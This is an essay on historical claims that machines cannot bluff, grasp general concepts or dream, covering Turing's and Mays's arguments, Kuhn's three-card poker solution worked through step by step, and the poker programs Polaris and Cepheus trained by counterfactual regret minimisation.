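# Can Machines Bluff, Grasp General Concepts or Dream? Claims About What Machines Cannot Do

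## Turing's reply to "a machine will never do X"

A disability claim has the form "a machine will never do X". People were making such claims about computers before anyone had finished building one. The name comes from a heading in a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, who collected several of them and tried to explain why people believed them. Three disability claims are that machines cannot bluff, cannot grasp general concepts and cannot dream. They come from different sources and rest on quite different grounds.

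In July 2007 a poker program called Polaris played two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, in Vancouver. Ayres, reporting on that one match for The Times in *How to beat a computer*, made the plainest claim about bluffing, that it was the one thing computers "still cannot do better than us". *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) contains an early claim related to the one about concepts. It lists "use words properly" among the things Turing's contemporaries said, mostly without giving reasons, that no machine would ever do. A general concept is a representation that applies to indefinitely many cases, including new ones, and using the word "triangle" properly requires being able to apply it to a triangle one has never seen. The claim about dreams appears in *Can Machines Think?*, a reply to Turing by Mays, a philosopher at the University of Manchester. To explain the word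 "machine", Mays looked it up in the Oxford English Dictionary and concluded that people usually mean by it something that "does not indulge in reverie when at its task".

Turing's paper is best known for the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He proposed asking whether a machine could do well at this game instead of whether machines can think. By Mays's count, twelve of the paper's twenty-seven pages deal with objections, the fifth of which is headed "Arguments from Various Disabilities".

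### Generalising from the machines one has seen

The objector in this passage grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but says "you will never be able to make one to do X". This position is easy to defend because if somebody later builds a machine that does X, the objector can grant that too and move on to Y.

Turing offers sixteen examples of X, which do not include bluffing or dreaming. Several are social or moral: being kind, being friendly, telling right from wrong, falling in love, and making someone fall in love with it. Others are more intellectual: having initiative, being resourceful, learning from experience, using words properly, thinking about itself, and doing something really new. The rest are being beautiful, having a sense of humour, behaving in as many different ways as a man, making mistakes, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

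Turing observes that people usually give no support for these statements, and he thinks most of them come from induction that the speaker hardly notices. A man has seen thousands of machines. They were ugly, each served one narrow purpose and was useless for a slightly different one, and none behaved in more than a few ways. He concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing traces many of these limitations to the very small storage capacity of most machines, and he says that the complaint that machines cannot behave in many different ways is just a complaint about storage.

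Turing compares this reasoning to that of English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Everyone they have met does speak English, but they have met people from only one small region, and another hundred conversations in the same village would not improve the sample. Turing says induction about human works and customs is reliable only if it draws on a very large part of space and time. Someone who had seen ten thousand looms, pumps and printing presses had likewise seen only a narrow range of possible machines. Turing gives a recent example of the same error. A few years earlier, people who heard what digital computers could do, but not how engineers built them, tended not to believe it.

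This explains why people might hold the belief on poor grounds, but to show that the belief is false, Turing needed some reason to think digital computers differ from looms. His reason is universality. A digital computer moves in jumps from one definite state to another. Given a table that describes how any other machine of that type behaves, it can work out what the other machine would do and produce the same output. With enough storage and speed, one digital computer can therefore do the work of all the others, and a new task requires a new programme rather than a new machine. The old observation that each machine serves a single purpose does not hold for digital computers.

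Universality leaves open whether there is a programme for kindness or humour. Turing acknowledged this in his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which Gonçalves (2023) dates to 15 May 1951. He said the wisest criticism of the phrase "electronic brains" was that nobody yet knew how to programme a computer to behave like a brain. Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming, but computers then were also short of storage. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits, and he said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than a thousand million. That is 125 megabytes, a small fraction of what any modern phone can store, so storage is no longer the obstacle.

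The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* reads the passage in much the same way, as a reply to a weak inductive argument, but also raises a separate doubt about the list. An intelligent creature from elsewhere in the universe might not like strawberries, and it would be odd to count that against it. Turing partly agreed, since he thought a machine might be made to enjoy the dish but that trying would be idiotic. The item mattered to him only because shared pleasures have something to do with friendliness.

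### Lovelace, Hartree and the missing evidence

An in-principle claim is a claim that no machine of any design could do X. People easily move from a claim about existing machines to an in-principle claim, as the man with his thousands of machines does. Ayres's sentence, with its "still", is about existing machines. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made an in-principle claim when he declared in a 1949 lecture that "no mechanism could feel" pleasure at its successes. Turing explicitly asked whether there are imaginable computers that would do well in the game, not whether the computers available in 1950 would.

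Turing draws the same distinction in his reply to Ada Lovelace. In 1842 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing took his reading of this remark from the mathematician Douglas Hartree, who had quoted it in a book on calculating machines. Hartree denied that it ruled out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", though many people have taken it as proof that computers cannot be original. He called it a stimulating and open question whether such equipment was possible in principle, and said that the machines built or planned in Lovelace's day did not seem to have this property.

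Turing agreed with Hartree, but noted that Hartree claimed only that Lovelace's evidence did not encourage her to believe the machines had the ability. A machine may have an ability that nobody has yet seen, and Turing thought this might even be true of the Analytical Engine. It was a universal machine, so if any discrete-state machine can originate something, Babbage's engine could have imitated that machine, given enough storage and speed and the right programme. In his 1951 talk, Turing said that Lovelace was right about how people use computers, but that her remark does not settle how they could use them.

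Turing was less convincing on a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he calculated in a hurry and guessed wrong about what they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues found this reply superficial, because a programmer's carelessness does not make the computer the origin of anything. That seems a fair criticism of Turing's example of a misjudged voltage. His 1951 talk has a better version, in which a person gives the machine a programme without knowing its consequences, as one plants a seed without understanding germination, and something interesting and unforeseen comes up. Turing was inclined to credit the machine with having originated it. The encyclopedia answers Bringsjord that people originate something in nearly every conversation,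 by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, but leaves open whether a computer could do the same. Present-day chatbots do this constantly, so computers can originate things in that modest sense.

### Mistakes on purpose

Turing found the claim that machines cannot make mistakes curious. He suggested it might mean that an interrogator could identify the machine by setting it sums, because it would be too accurate. He replied that a machine programmed for the imitation game would deliberately make mistakes, chosen to mislead the interrogator. A hardware fault might still give the machine away by causing it to choose a mistake that no person would make.

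He also thought the claim confused two senses of "mistake". An error of functioning is a breakdown that makes the machine depart from its design, and the abstract machines of philosophical discussion by definition cannot have one. An error of conclusion is a false statement in the output, which any machine can produce. It could type "0 = 1" repeatedly or, in a more realistic case, draw conclusions by induction and sometimes get them wrong.

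The paper contains what looks like a deliberate mistake. One of the sample questions for the game is to add 34957 to 70764, and after a pause of about thirty seconds the reply is 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, so it may be a slip, but it fits his later remark that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. If a machine had given this answer on purpose, an examiner would have recorded a failure even though the machine could add.

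This is the difference between capability, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and performance, which is what it did in a particular test. Good performance is usually decent evidence of capability, unless it came from luck or leaked answers. Bad performance is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the conditions or in what the system was set up to do. With current systems, it can also be unclear exactly what was tested. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and reason in steps. For a given task, they place it in a scaffold, which is the surrounding code, prompts and tools; some test reports call this a harness. The same model's performance can vary from bad to good depending on the scaffold.

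Turing's misleading machine is also somewhat relevant to bluffing. It chooses its mistakes for their effect on what its opponent will believe, which is most of what a bluffer does, and Turing describes this as ordinary programming. However, he gives no method for choosing the mistakes, and poker is harder because the opponent can call the bluff.

### The argument from consciousness in disguise

Turing also suspected that many claims about what machines cannot do are disguised forms of what he called the argument from consciousness. His example of that argument was a lecture by Jefferson, who would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Jefferson insisted that the machine must actually feel, not just artificially signal feeling.

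One of Turing's own experiments shows how an objection about what machines can do may be a disguised objection about their inner life. Someone might say that a machine cannot learn from experience. Turing describes a machine in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward signal makes them more likely, and he reports having taught such a machine a few things. The objector will probably reply that this is not really learning. Turing remarks that describing a method seldom makes much impression, because people feel that any such method is mechanical and therefore "really rather base". If the objector would reject any method at all, the real objection is that the machine lacks an inner life, which no demonstration of learning could supply.

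Turing replied to the argument from consciousness that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. We avoid this solipsism with a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason not to extend it to a machine that could defend its own sonnet under examination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ideas in Jefferson's passage: that only the thinker can be certain of its thinking, that a mind must know what it has done, and that intellect cannot exist apart from desire and emotion. The charge of solipsism addresses only the first, and Turing's only reply to the other two was the imagined examination.

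Turing also suspected that people made such claims for comfort. In his 1951 talk, he said that speakers on this subject customarily offer "a grain of comfort", some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He could offer none because he believed "no such bounds can be set". In 2007, Ayres introduced the news about bluffing as reassurance for people who fear that machines may one day rule them. A comforting claim can still be true, and Turing's claim about bounds goes further than his arguments, which show only that the objectors had not established a limit. Elsewhere in the 1950 paper, he accepted that mathematical logic sets some limits on any particular machine.

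### What Mays thought Turing had missed

Mays accused Turing of offering Jefferson a false choice. People can be directly aware of their own states and still have indirect knowledge of other people's, so nobody has to choose between solipsism and accepting the imitation game. This seems right, but Mays still needs to explain why the indirect evidence should count for people and not for machines.

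Mays's answer was partly about words. He noticed that the X in a disability claim is generally a psychological term or a value judgement. "Enjoyment" gets its meaning from private feelings, which a description of valves and circuits cannot include, so for Mays it makes no sense to speak of a machine enjoying strawberries. He conceded that the puzzle was in a way of our own making, because we define machines as things without thought or feeling. His argument is worth very little as a forecast, because if somebody built a device that dreamed, his definitions would only require us to call it something other than a machine. He proposed "robot" for devices that fall between man and ordinary machines.

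His argument about process was stronger. "What is important is not what it does, but how it does it", he wrote. A machine might take intelligence tests faster than any child, but nobody would seriously credit it with intelligence. The logic machines of his day developed every combination of the premises, struck out the inconsistent ones and displayed the rest. He saw this as mere sorting, without insight. Similarly, a man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the newspaper has not exercised judgement.

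Picking the winner of one race with a pin is a good example of a right answer that shows nothing, but picking the winner every year that way would need explaining. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates a behaviourist view of the imitation game, on which thinking is just behaving as if one thinks, from an inductive view, on which success is evidence of thinking. Mays's example damages the behaviourist view much more than the inductive one. His remark about sorting is also close to what Turing had predicted, since he describes a mechanical method and finds it too low to count as thinking. But he also had a rival account that evidence could bear on, in which people think in organised wholes that are more than the sum of their parts.

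Mays also objected to the word "imaginable". He pointed out that there is no logical reason why an elephant should not have wings, but there may be excellent physical ones. He believed, though he put it cautiously, that engineers were already finding an optimum limit to the size of computing machines. Computers have since passed the limit he had in mind, but his general point still holds, because showing that logic allows a machine to do X does not show that anyone can build one. To support his side he quoted Hartree, whom Turing had also quoted, as saying that the designer and the operator do all the thinking beforehand. The two quotations are compatible, since the one Mays chose describes how people worked with the machines of 1950 and Turing's leaves open what they might build later.

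Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the machine does X", which has at least three readings. On the behavioural reading, the machine acts as if it does X. A bluff is a bet with a weak hand, made so that a better hand may fold, and a poker program bluffs in this sense if its betting follows that pattern. On the mechanistic reading, the machine's inner workings must do X. A program has the concept "triangle" if something inside it picks out triangles in general, rather than matching each new picture against stored ones. On the experiential reading, doing X must feel like something to the machine, so a computer that runs through its stored records overnight dreams only if it experiences something as it does so. The claims about bluffing, concepts and dreaming can each take any of these readings, and evidence against one version may not count against the others. A stronger poker program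 would fully answer Ayres but have no bearing on Jefferson, who also denied that a machine could feel grief when its valves fuse.

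## How a bluff is calculated: a three-card game

Turing gave no method for choosing his machine's misleading mistakes, but a method for bluffing already existed. The mathematician John von Neumann had published the theory behind it in 1928, before there were computers to run it. In 1950, the year of Turing's paper, Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* solved a game small enough to check by hand.

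Kuhn began with the usual view that psychological aspects such as bluffing made poker "inaccessible to mathematical treatment". The French mathematician Émile Borel had given a careful version of this view in the 1920s. As Leonard (2006) recounts in *From Chess to Catastrophe*, Borel pointed out that a large bet suggests a good hand unless the bettor is bluffing, so the bet itself changes the probabilities that the opponent has to judge. He thought players could learn little more from mathematics than to vary their play so that opponents couldn't detect a pattern, and that the rest took a good psychologist.

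Trying to outguess an opponent can also go on endlessly. *A Beautiful Math* (Siegfried, 2006) retells an example from the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in which Sherlock Holmes tries to elude Professor Moriarty on the way from London to Paris. Moriarty may anticipate Holmes's plan, Holmes may anticipate that, and so on. A poker player who wonders whether a bet is a bluff is in much the same position. If the reasoning never ends, it seems that the winner must be whoever reads the other person better.

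### Von Neumann's way out of the guessing

Matching pennies is the simplest game with this problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a penny if the coins match and the other wins it if they differ, so a player who always chooses heads loses to anyone who notices. Von Neumann had the player choose a probability for each side and then draw the move at random. The opponent can't find out what the player will do, because the player doesn't know either. If the probabilities are fifty-fifty, the opponent wins nothing on average, however well they judge character.

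A rule like this, which chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, is called a mixed strategy. A pure strategy fixes one action for each situation. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Matching pennies has an equilibrium in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

Borel had found best strategies in some special cases but, according to Siegfried, doubted that anyone could prove that a best strategy exists in general. Von Neumann proved that one exists for every finite two-player game in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Each player has a strategy, possibly a mixed one, that guarantees a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the other does. According to Leonard, von Neumann concluded that it makes no difference which player is the better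 psychologist.

That is true for a player who is content with the guaranteed average. A player who wants to win more from a weak opponent has to work out what the opponent is doing wrong, so there is still some need for Borel's psychologist. In 1938 Borel still thought that a real game had too many variables for anyone to write down the equations, and in practice he was right for a long time.

The theorem implies that the best poker strategy includes some bluffs, as players already knew from experience. If a player bets only strong hands, opponents fold everything mediocre, so the strong hands win very little. If some of the bets come from weak hands, opponents can't fold so safely, but if too many do, opponents will call. The best rate of bluffing is between these extremes and can be calculated. Von Neumann mentioned the necessity of bluffing in his 1928 paper and took the agreement between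 this result and players' rules of thumb as support for his theory.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern analyzed simplified poker in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In *Computer Poker*, Billings credits them with showing that any sound strategy must bluff with a certain frequency, but adds that their games were too far from real poker to be of much practical use. In *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, Ferguson and Ferguson give a short solution of one of these games. Each player antes one unit and receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player either checks, in which case the higher hand takes the antes, or bets, and the second player then calls or folds. If the bet is two units, the first player should bet with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with the rest. The second player should call with hands above 5/9.

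A player gives up least by bluffing with the very worst hands instead of the fairly bad ones. With either, the player expects to lose if the opponent calls a bluff, but a fairly bad hand has some chance of winning if the player checks.

In this solution, the first player bluffs without randomising, because the random deal is enough to hide the hand. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that this depends on having only one bet size. If the first player can choose among many sizes, that equilibrium no longer exists, and in Norman's solution the player bluffs at random with low hands. In Kuhn's game, the players have to randomise because a deal from only three cards doesn't provide enough variety.

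### Three cards and one bet

The deck is a jack, a queen and a king (J, Q and K). Each player antes one unit and takes a card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player ("he") may check or bet one unit. If he bets, the second player ("she") calls or folds. If he checks, she may check or bet one unit. If she also checks, the higher card wins the antes. If she bets, he calls or folds. Nobody can raise. A player therefore wins or loses one unit if somebody folds or both check, and two units if somebody calls.

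Kuhn contrasted the three possible hands in his game with the 2,598,960 in ordinary five-card poker. His game has six possible deals, and the betting can go five ways in each, which makes thirty possible plays. He argued that the full game was difficult because of the computation it required, and that the small game seemed to keep many of poker's essential features.

Neither player should call with J, which can't win, or fold K, which can't lose. After he checks, she has no reason to bet with Q, because he will fold J and call with K. For a similar reason, he does at least as well by checking Q as by betting it. The remaining question is how often she should bluff with J after he checks.

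Suppose that he holds Q, has checked, and now faces a bet. She has J or K, and before she bet these were equally likely. She always bets K, and she bets J with some probability *b*. So for every real bet there are *b* bluffs, and the chance that she is bluffing is *b*/(1 + *b*). If he calls, he wins 2 against J and loses 2 against K, for an average of (−2 + 2*b*)/(1 + *b*). If he folds, he loses his ante, which is −1. The two choices are equally good for him when:

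(−2 + 2*b*)/(1 + *b*) = −1
−2 + 2*b* = −1 − *b*
*b* = 1/3

His indifference matters because one third is the only bluffing rate at which neither player has a reason to change. If she bluffed less, he should always fold Q, but then she would do better by bluffing with every J. If she bluffed more, he should always call with Q, and then every bluff would lose her two units instead of one, so she should stop bluffing.

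At this rate, when he holds Q, one in four of her bets after a check is a bluff. Calling then breaks even for him, since he risks one unit to win the three already in the middle. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives a more general rule. The bluffing rate is (1/(1 + *m*)) × (*P*/(1 − *P*)), where *m* is the number of units in the pot before a one-unit bet and *P* is the apparent probability that the bettor has the better hand. Here *m* is 2 and *P* is one half, which again gives one third.

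If he bets first and she holds Q, she calls one time in three. He can choose any rate between zero and one third for betting with J, as long as he bets with K three times as often and calls with Q at his rate for J plus one third. If he picks zero, he always checks at the start and calls with Q a third of the time, so he can play perfectly without bluffing, while she has to bluff.

When both play this way, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand, so the value of the game to him is −1/18. Kuhn attributed the loss to having to act first.

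### What it costs never to bluff

Now suppose she never bluffs with J but changes nothing else. The table shows his average result with each card if he responds as well as he can.

| His card | She bluffs with J one time in three | She never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| J | −1 | −1 |
| Q | −1/3 | 0 |
| K | +7/6 | +7/6 |
| Average over the three cards | −1/18 | +1/18 |

If he holds J, he can check and give up, which loses 1. If he bets and she holds K, she always calls and he loses 2. If she holds Q, she folds two times in three and calls one time in three, so he breaks even on average. Averaged over her two possible cards, betting loses 1, the same as checking.

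If he has K, he can bet. If she has J, she folds and he wins 1. If she has Q, she calls one time in three, so he wins 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4/3 on average. His average win across the two cases is 7/6. Her not bluffing with J after a check doesn't affect this, because he hasn't checked.

The whole difference comes from the hands in which he holds Q. He checks. If she has K, she bets, he folds, and he loses 1. If she has J, she bluffs one time in three, the equilibrium rate, and he folds the better hand and loses 1. The other two times she checks and he wins 1 at the showdown, so he averages −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 against J. K and J are equally likely, so his average with Q is −1/3. Calling her bets would give him the same average, because the bluffing rate was chosen to make calling and folding equally good. If she never bluffed, he could safely fold to every bet, losing 1 to K and winning 1 from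 J, for an average of zero.

The three cards are equally likely, so his average result per hand is a third of the total for the three cards. Against the bluffer, the total is −1 − 1/3 + 7/6 = −1/6, so he loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand. Against the honest player, the total is −1 + 0 + 7/6 = 1/6, so he wins an average of 1/18. Playing honestly instead of bluffing therefore lowers her average result by 1/9 of a unit per hand.

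Giving up her bluffs costs her only if he notices that she is honest and starts folding Q when she bets. If he keeps to one of his equilibrium strategies, she loses nothing, because he still calls some of her kings with Q. He can also exploit her if she bluffs too often. If she bluffs with every J, he should call with every Q and check his kings to let her bet into them. He then averages +1/6 per hand, three times what he makes by exploiting her honesty.

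She also has to choose her bluffs unpredictably. A player who bluffed with exactly every third jack would soon become predictable, and Borel remarked that people find such patterns very hard to avoid. A conventional program can use a random-number generator. Whether language models can randomise unaided is a separate question. Programs later found approximate strategies of this kind for games far larger than Kuhn's.

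### Is it a bluff if nobody means to deceive?

A very simple program could play the second seat perfectly using a short table of cards and probabilities. One line would be "J after a check: bet one time in three". The table contains nothing about the opponent, so a natural objection is that the program isn't really bluffing.

Definitions of bluffing differ on whether it requires an intention to deceive. The game-design text *topical media & game development* describes a bluffing poker player as "trying to give a false impression" of the hand. Ferguson and Ferguson use the word for a bet that the player knows will lose if the opponent, playing well, calls it. Their definition requires some knowledge of the game but no wish to deceive. Outside his proofs, von Neumann also talked about bluffing in terms of other people's minds. In a remark that Harford (2006) quotes in *The poker machine*, he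 said that real life consists of "little tactics of deception" and of asking what the other man will think one means to do. According to The Forward, he made the remark to the mathematician Jacob Bronowski in a taxi.

Kuhn's game shows that a machine can bluff in the behavioural sense. A jack can never win once the opponent calls, so betting with it can gain only if the opponent folds a better hand. The program makes that bet at the best possible rate, and opponents holding a queen do fold to it. In 1950 it was still an open question whether a machine could bluff well against people in full-sized poker.

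The best argument for requiring intent is probably the example of a beginner with bad eyesight who mistakes a jack for a king one time in three, and otherwise plays her cards as Kuhn recommends after a check. Over thousands of hands, her bets would match the equilibrium, but she would never have bluffed, because each time she bet she thought she had a king. The right pattern of bets is therefore not enough. She seems to lack the aim of making a better hand fold, and the table has no such aim either. Her case is harder to answer than Mays's example of picking the Derby winner with a pin, because she keeps getting the pattern right.

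One can reply that the beginner and the program would play differently if the stakes changed. Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes. As long as the bet is less than twice the ante, the second player's bluffing rate is the bet divided by the sum of the bet and two antes. The rate falls to one fifth when the bet is half the ante, and when the bet reaches twice the ante, there is an equilibrium in which nobody bluffs. The beginner would still misread a third of her jacks, but a program that calculates the rate would adjust it, because the new stakes change when the opponent would do better to fold. The program bluffs because of the effect on the opponent's choice, and that is a large part of what we mean when we say that a person bets to make someone fold.

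This reply seems good for a program that does the calculation, but weaker for one that only looks up the answer in a fixed table, because the purpose then belongs to whoever worked out the numbers. If a professional memorised the same table and secretly rolled a die, other players would still say she was bluffing, but someone who thinks bluffing requires intent can answer that she knows what the bet is for.

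An equilibrium bluff doesn't need to mislead anyone about the odds. The first player may know her whole strategy. When he holds Q and sees a bet, he can correctly work out that she has K three times in four, but he doesn't know whether she has it this time. If bluffing required fooling him about the odds, a person who played Kuhn's strategy perfectly against a well-informed opponent wouldn't be bluffing either, so that requirement seems too strict.

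A stricter mechanistic reading could require, for instance, that the player internally represent what the opponent believes. One can reasonably ask whether a particular program does this, but Kuhn's solution shows that a player can bluff at the best rate without it. A program that tracked what its opponent probably thought it was holding would meet this stricter requirement, at least in part. It would still not satisfy someone who takes the experiential reading and thinks a bluffer has to feel the risk.

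## Poker programs since the human victory of 2007

The human players Laak and Eslami narrowly beat Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, at an artificial-intelligence conference on 23 and 24 July 2007. Ayres took their victory as proof of his claim about bluffing, and wrote that their bluffing and risk-taking had been too much for the machine.

The game was heads-up limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means two people play, and "limit" means the rules fix the size of the bets and the number of raises. Each player holds two private cards, five more are dealt face up for both to use, and there are four rounds of betting.

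Luck can easily outweigh skill over a few hundred hands, so the organisers used a duplicate format. Laak and Eslami each played Polaris in separate rooms. Both rooms used the same deals with the hands swapped, so if Laak had a run of good cards against Polaris, Polaris had the same run against Eslami. The match had four sessions of 500 hands per table. The two players' combined result decided each session, and a margin of $250 or less counted as a draw.

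| Session | Eslami | Laak | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$395 | −$465 | −$70 | Draw |
| 2 | −$2,495 | +$1,570 | −$925 | Polaris won |
| 3 | −$635 | +$1,455 | +$820 | Humans won |
| 4 | +$460 | +$110 | +$570 | Humans won |
| Total | −$2,275 | +$2,670 | +$395 | |

The humans finished $395 ahead over 3,990 hands, or about ten cents a hand in a game where the smaller bet was $10. *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the University of Alberta's results page as organiser, reports no statistically significant difference in skill. It adds that Polaris may have made slightly better decisions overall, though this was the judgement of the people who built it. The University of Alberta also noted that one or two hands could account for the $395 margin, if Polaris folded where the human with the same cards played on.

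We also can't judge from these totals who bluffed better, because they mix bluffs with calls, folds and bets on good hands. One detail in Ayres's own article suggests that Polaris coped quite well with bluffing. Eslami was down almost $1,000 early in the last session, and he blamed this on the program having learned that he was usually bluffing when he played certain hands.

*In Poker Match Against a Machine, Humans Are Better Bluffers* (Markoff, 2007) covered the same match for The New York Times. Despite the headline, Markoff expected that computers might soon dominate poker as they already dominated chess. Polaris was $995 ahead after two sessions, and Eslami said it had been beating him "like a drum". For the third session, the Alberta team replaced the single program with several that played in different styles and a "coach" program that switched between them. Markoff reported that this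 change backfired. Both players told him that Polaris had challenged them far more than their human opponents did.

### The rematch in 2008

A year later, Polaris played the same game against seven players from Stoxpoker, a poker coaching website. They played six matches of 500 duplicate hands, two remotely and then four live in Las Vegas. Polaris won three, lost two and drew one, according to the table in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*. The six margins add up to $195,000 in Polaris's favor, in a game with a big blind of $1,000.

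Researchers usually give poker win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). The big blind is a bet that one player has to make before seeing any cards. The humans won by about 10 mbb/hand in 2007, and Polaris won by about 32 mbb/hand in 2008.

The rematch is only modest evidence that Polaris was the better player. It won by 195 big blinds over 6,000 hands, but in ordinary limit hold'em luck alone would often shift such a total by nearly 400, because the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds. Duplicate cards remove much of this luck, but not all. Still, a claim about what computers cannot do had lasted less than a year when a program beat a team of professionals.

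Harris (2008), in *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*, attributed the improvement partly to a new ability to recognise which common strategy a person was using and switch to a counter-strategy. He also mentioned an algorithm called "counter-factual regret", which he described as a way of tracking how humans played the hands that Polaris lost, though the published algorithm doesn't need any hands played by humans.

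### Learning from regret

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, which came out five months after the Vancouver match. It finds an approximate equilibrium by having a program play against itself:

1. The program plays both sides, at first choosing its actions at random.
2. At each decision, it calculates how much better or worse each available action would have done than what it actually did. This difference is the regret for not having taken that action.
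3. It adds up the regrets over all the games so far. The next time it faces that decision, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring actions whose total is negative.
4. After many repetitions, it averages all the strategies it has used.

The rule in the third step is called regret matching. If *R*(*a*) is the total regret for action *a*, and *R*⁺(*a*) is the larger of *R*(*a*) and zero, then the probability of choosing *a* is:

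*p*(*a*) = *R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*b*)

The sum in the denominator covers every available action *b*. If no action has positive regret, the program chooses among them with equal probability.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates the rule with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a game. Suppose you play rock and your opponent plays paper, so you lose a dollar. Paper would have drawn, which is one dollar better, and scissors would have won, which is two dollars better. Your regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2, so next time you play them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If you then play scissors and lose to rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0, the totals are 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

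This would work poorly against a clever opponent, who could do the same sums and exploit whatever you were about to favour. It works in self-play because both sides keep correcting for each other, though the strategy at any one moment may still be erratic. Neller and Lanctot stress that the average strategy, not the last one, approaches an equilibrium, and they say people often misunderstand this.

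In poker, players make several decisions in a row without seeing each other's cards, so the program keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can recognise, such as holding a jack after the opponent has checked. Kuhn's three-card game has twelve of these situations. The program also weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions would lead to that situation if the player were trying to reach it. The regrets are called counterfactual because of this assumption about the player.

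### Where the bluffs come from

The method produces a bluff after one pass through Kuhn's game. Suppose both sides begin by choosing each action half the time. The second player ("she") has a jack, and the first player ("he") has checked. If she checks too, she loses 1. If she bets, he folds half the time, even with a king, because he hasn't learned anything yet. Betting therefore averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2. Her current mixture averages −3/4, so her regret is +1/4 for betting and −1/4 for checking. The weighting multiplies both regrets by 1/6, which doesn't change the choice. Only betting has positive regret, so on the next pass she would bluff with every jack.

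He has been learning too. When he has a queen and she bets after his check, she is equally likely to have a jack or a king, since she is still betting at random. Calling breaks even and folding loses 1, so he starts to call. Her bluffs then lose two units instead of one, and her regret for not checking grows. As she bluffs less, he has more reason to fold. Her bluffing rate may swing widely during training, but its average approaches the equilibrium rate of one third.

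The program needs only the rules and the payoffs to arrive at bluffing, because betting with a jack sometimes does better than checking. The Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm said in Live Science's *How an Artificial Intelligence Learned to 'Bluff' at Poker* that people often think of bluffing as psychological, but it "still emerges as a strategic phenomenon".

### Cepheus and the solution of limit hold'em

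Kuhn's game has 12 situations that a player can tell apart, while heads-up limit hold'em has about 319 trillion. In the late 1990s the computer scientists Koller and Pfeffer wrote that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve full-scale poker. In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved this version of the game with a program called Cepheus.

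They used a faster variant of the regret method called CFR+, which never lets an action's total regret fall below zero. Under the original rule, an action that does badly early on can build up a large negative total, so the program may take many passes to start using it again after it becomes useful. CFR+ can bring it back immediately. The program had to handle about 14 trillion situations, even after equivalent ones were treated as one. It went through the whole game 1,579 times in 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

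Bowling and colleagues calculated that a perfect opponent who knew Cepheus's strategy could win 0.986 mbb/hand from it beyond the value of the game. This was below the 1 mbb/hand they had chosen as the threshold for calling the game essentially solved. They explained the threshold by imagining somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years. Even if that person played perfectly against Cepheus, a lifetime of results would not be enough to show with confidence that Cepheus had any weakness.

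This is much better evidence than a match because it covers every possible opponent. In heads-up limit hold'em, no player, however skilled at bluffing, can expect to win more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand against Cepheus. Ayres was writing about the same game, so his claim about it was false by 2015 at the latest, at least on the behavioural reading.

Michael Johanson, one of the researchers, said in Popular Science's *The Computer That Taught Itself To Bluff* that the team taught Cepheus only the rules, and that it worked out "this tricky psychological stuff" by playing against itself, including how to bluff and how to bet weakly with a strong hand. But when Cepheus plays, it mostly looks up its answers in an enormous table. It resembles the simple table-driven program for Kuhn's game, whose purpose arguably belonged to whoever had worked out the numbers. No person worked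 out Cepheus's numbers, so it is harder to say that its bluffs are somebody else's.

### No-limit poker

The result for limit hold'em doesn't apply to no-limit hold'em, where a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. A strategy for fixed bets doesn't cover most of the bets an opponent might make. The two-player no-limit game has more than 10^161 situations, too many to ever store in a computer. In Inside Science's *Programmers Take On Texas Hold 'em, And Win* (2015), Bowling said that probably nobody would ever solve it. Avi Rubin, a computer-security professor who plays poker, called the Alberta program "no threat to human poker players", because people mostly play more complicated games, often with eight or nine at a table.

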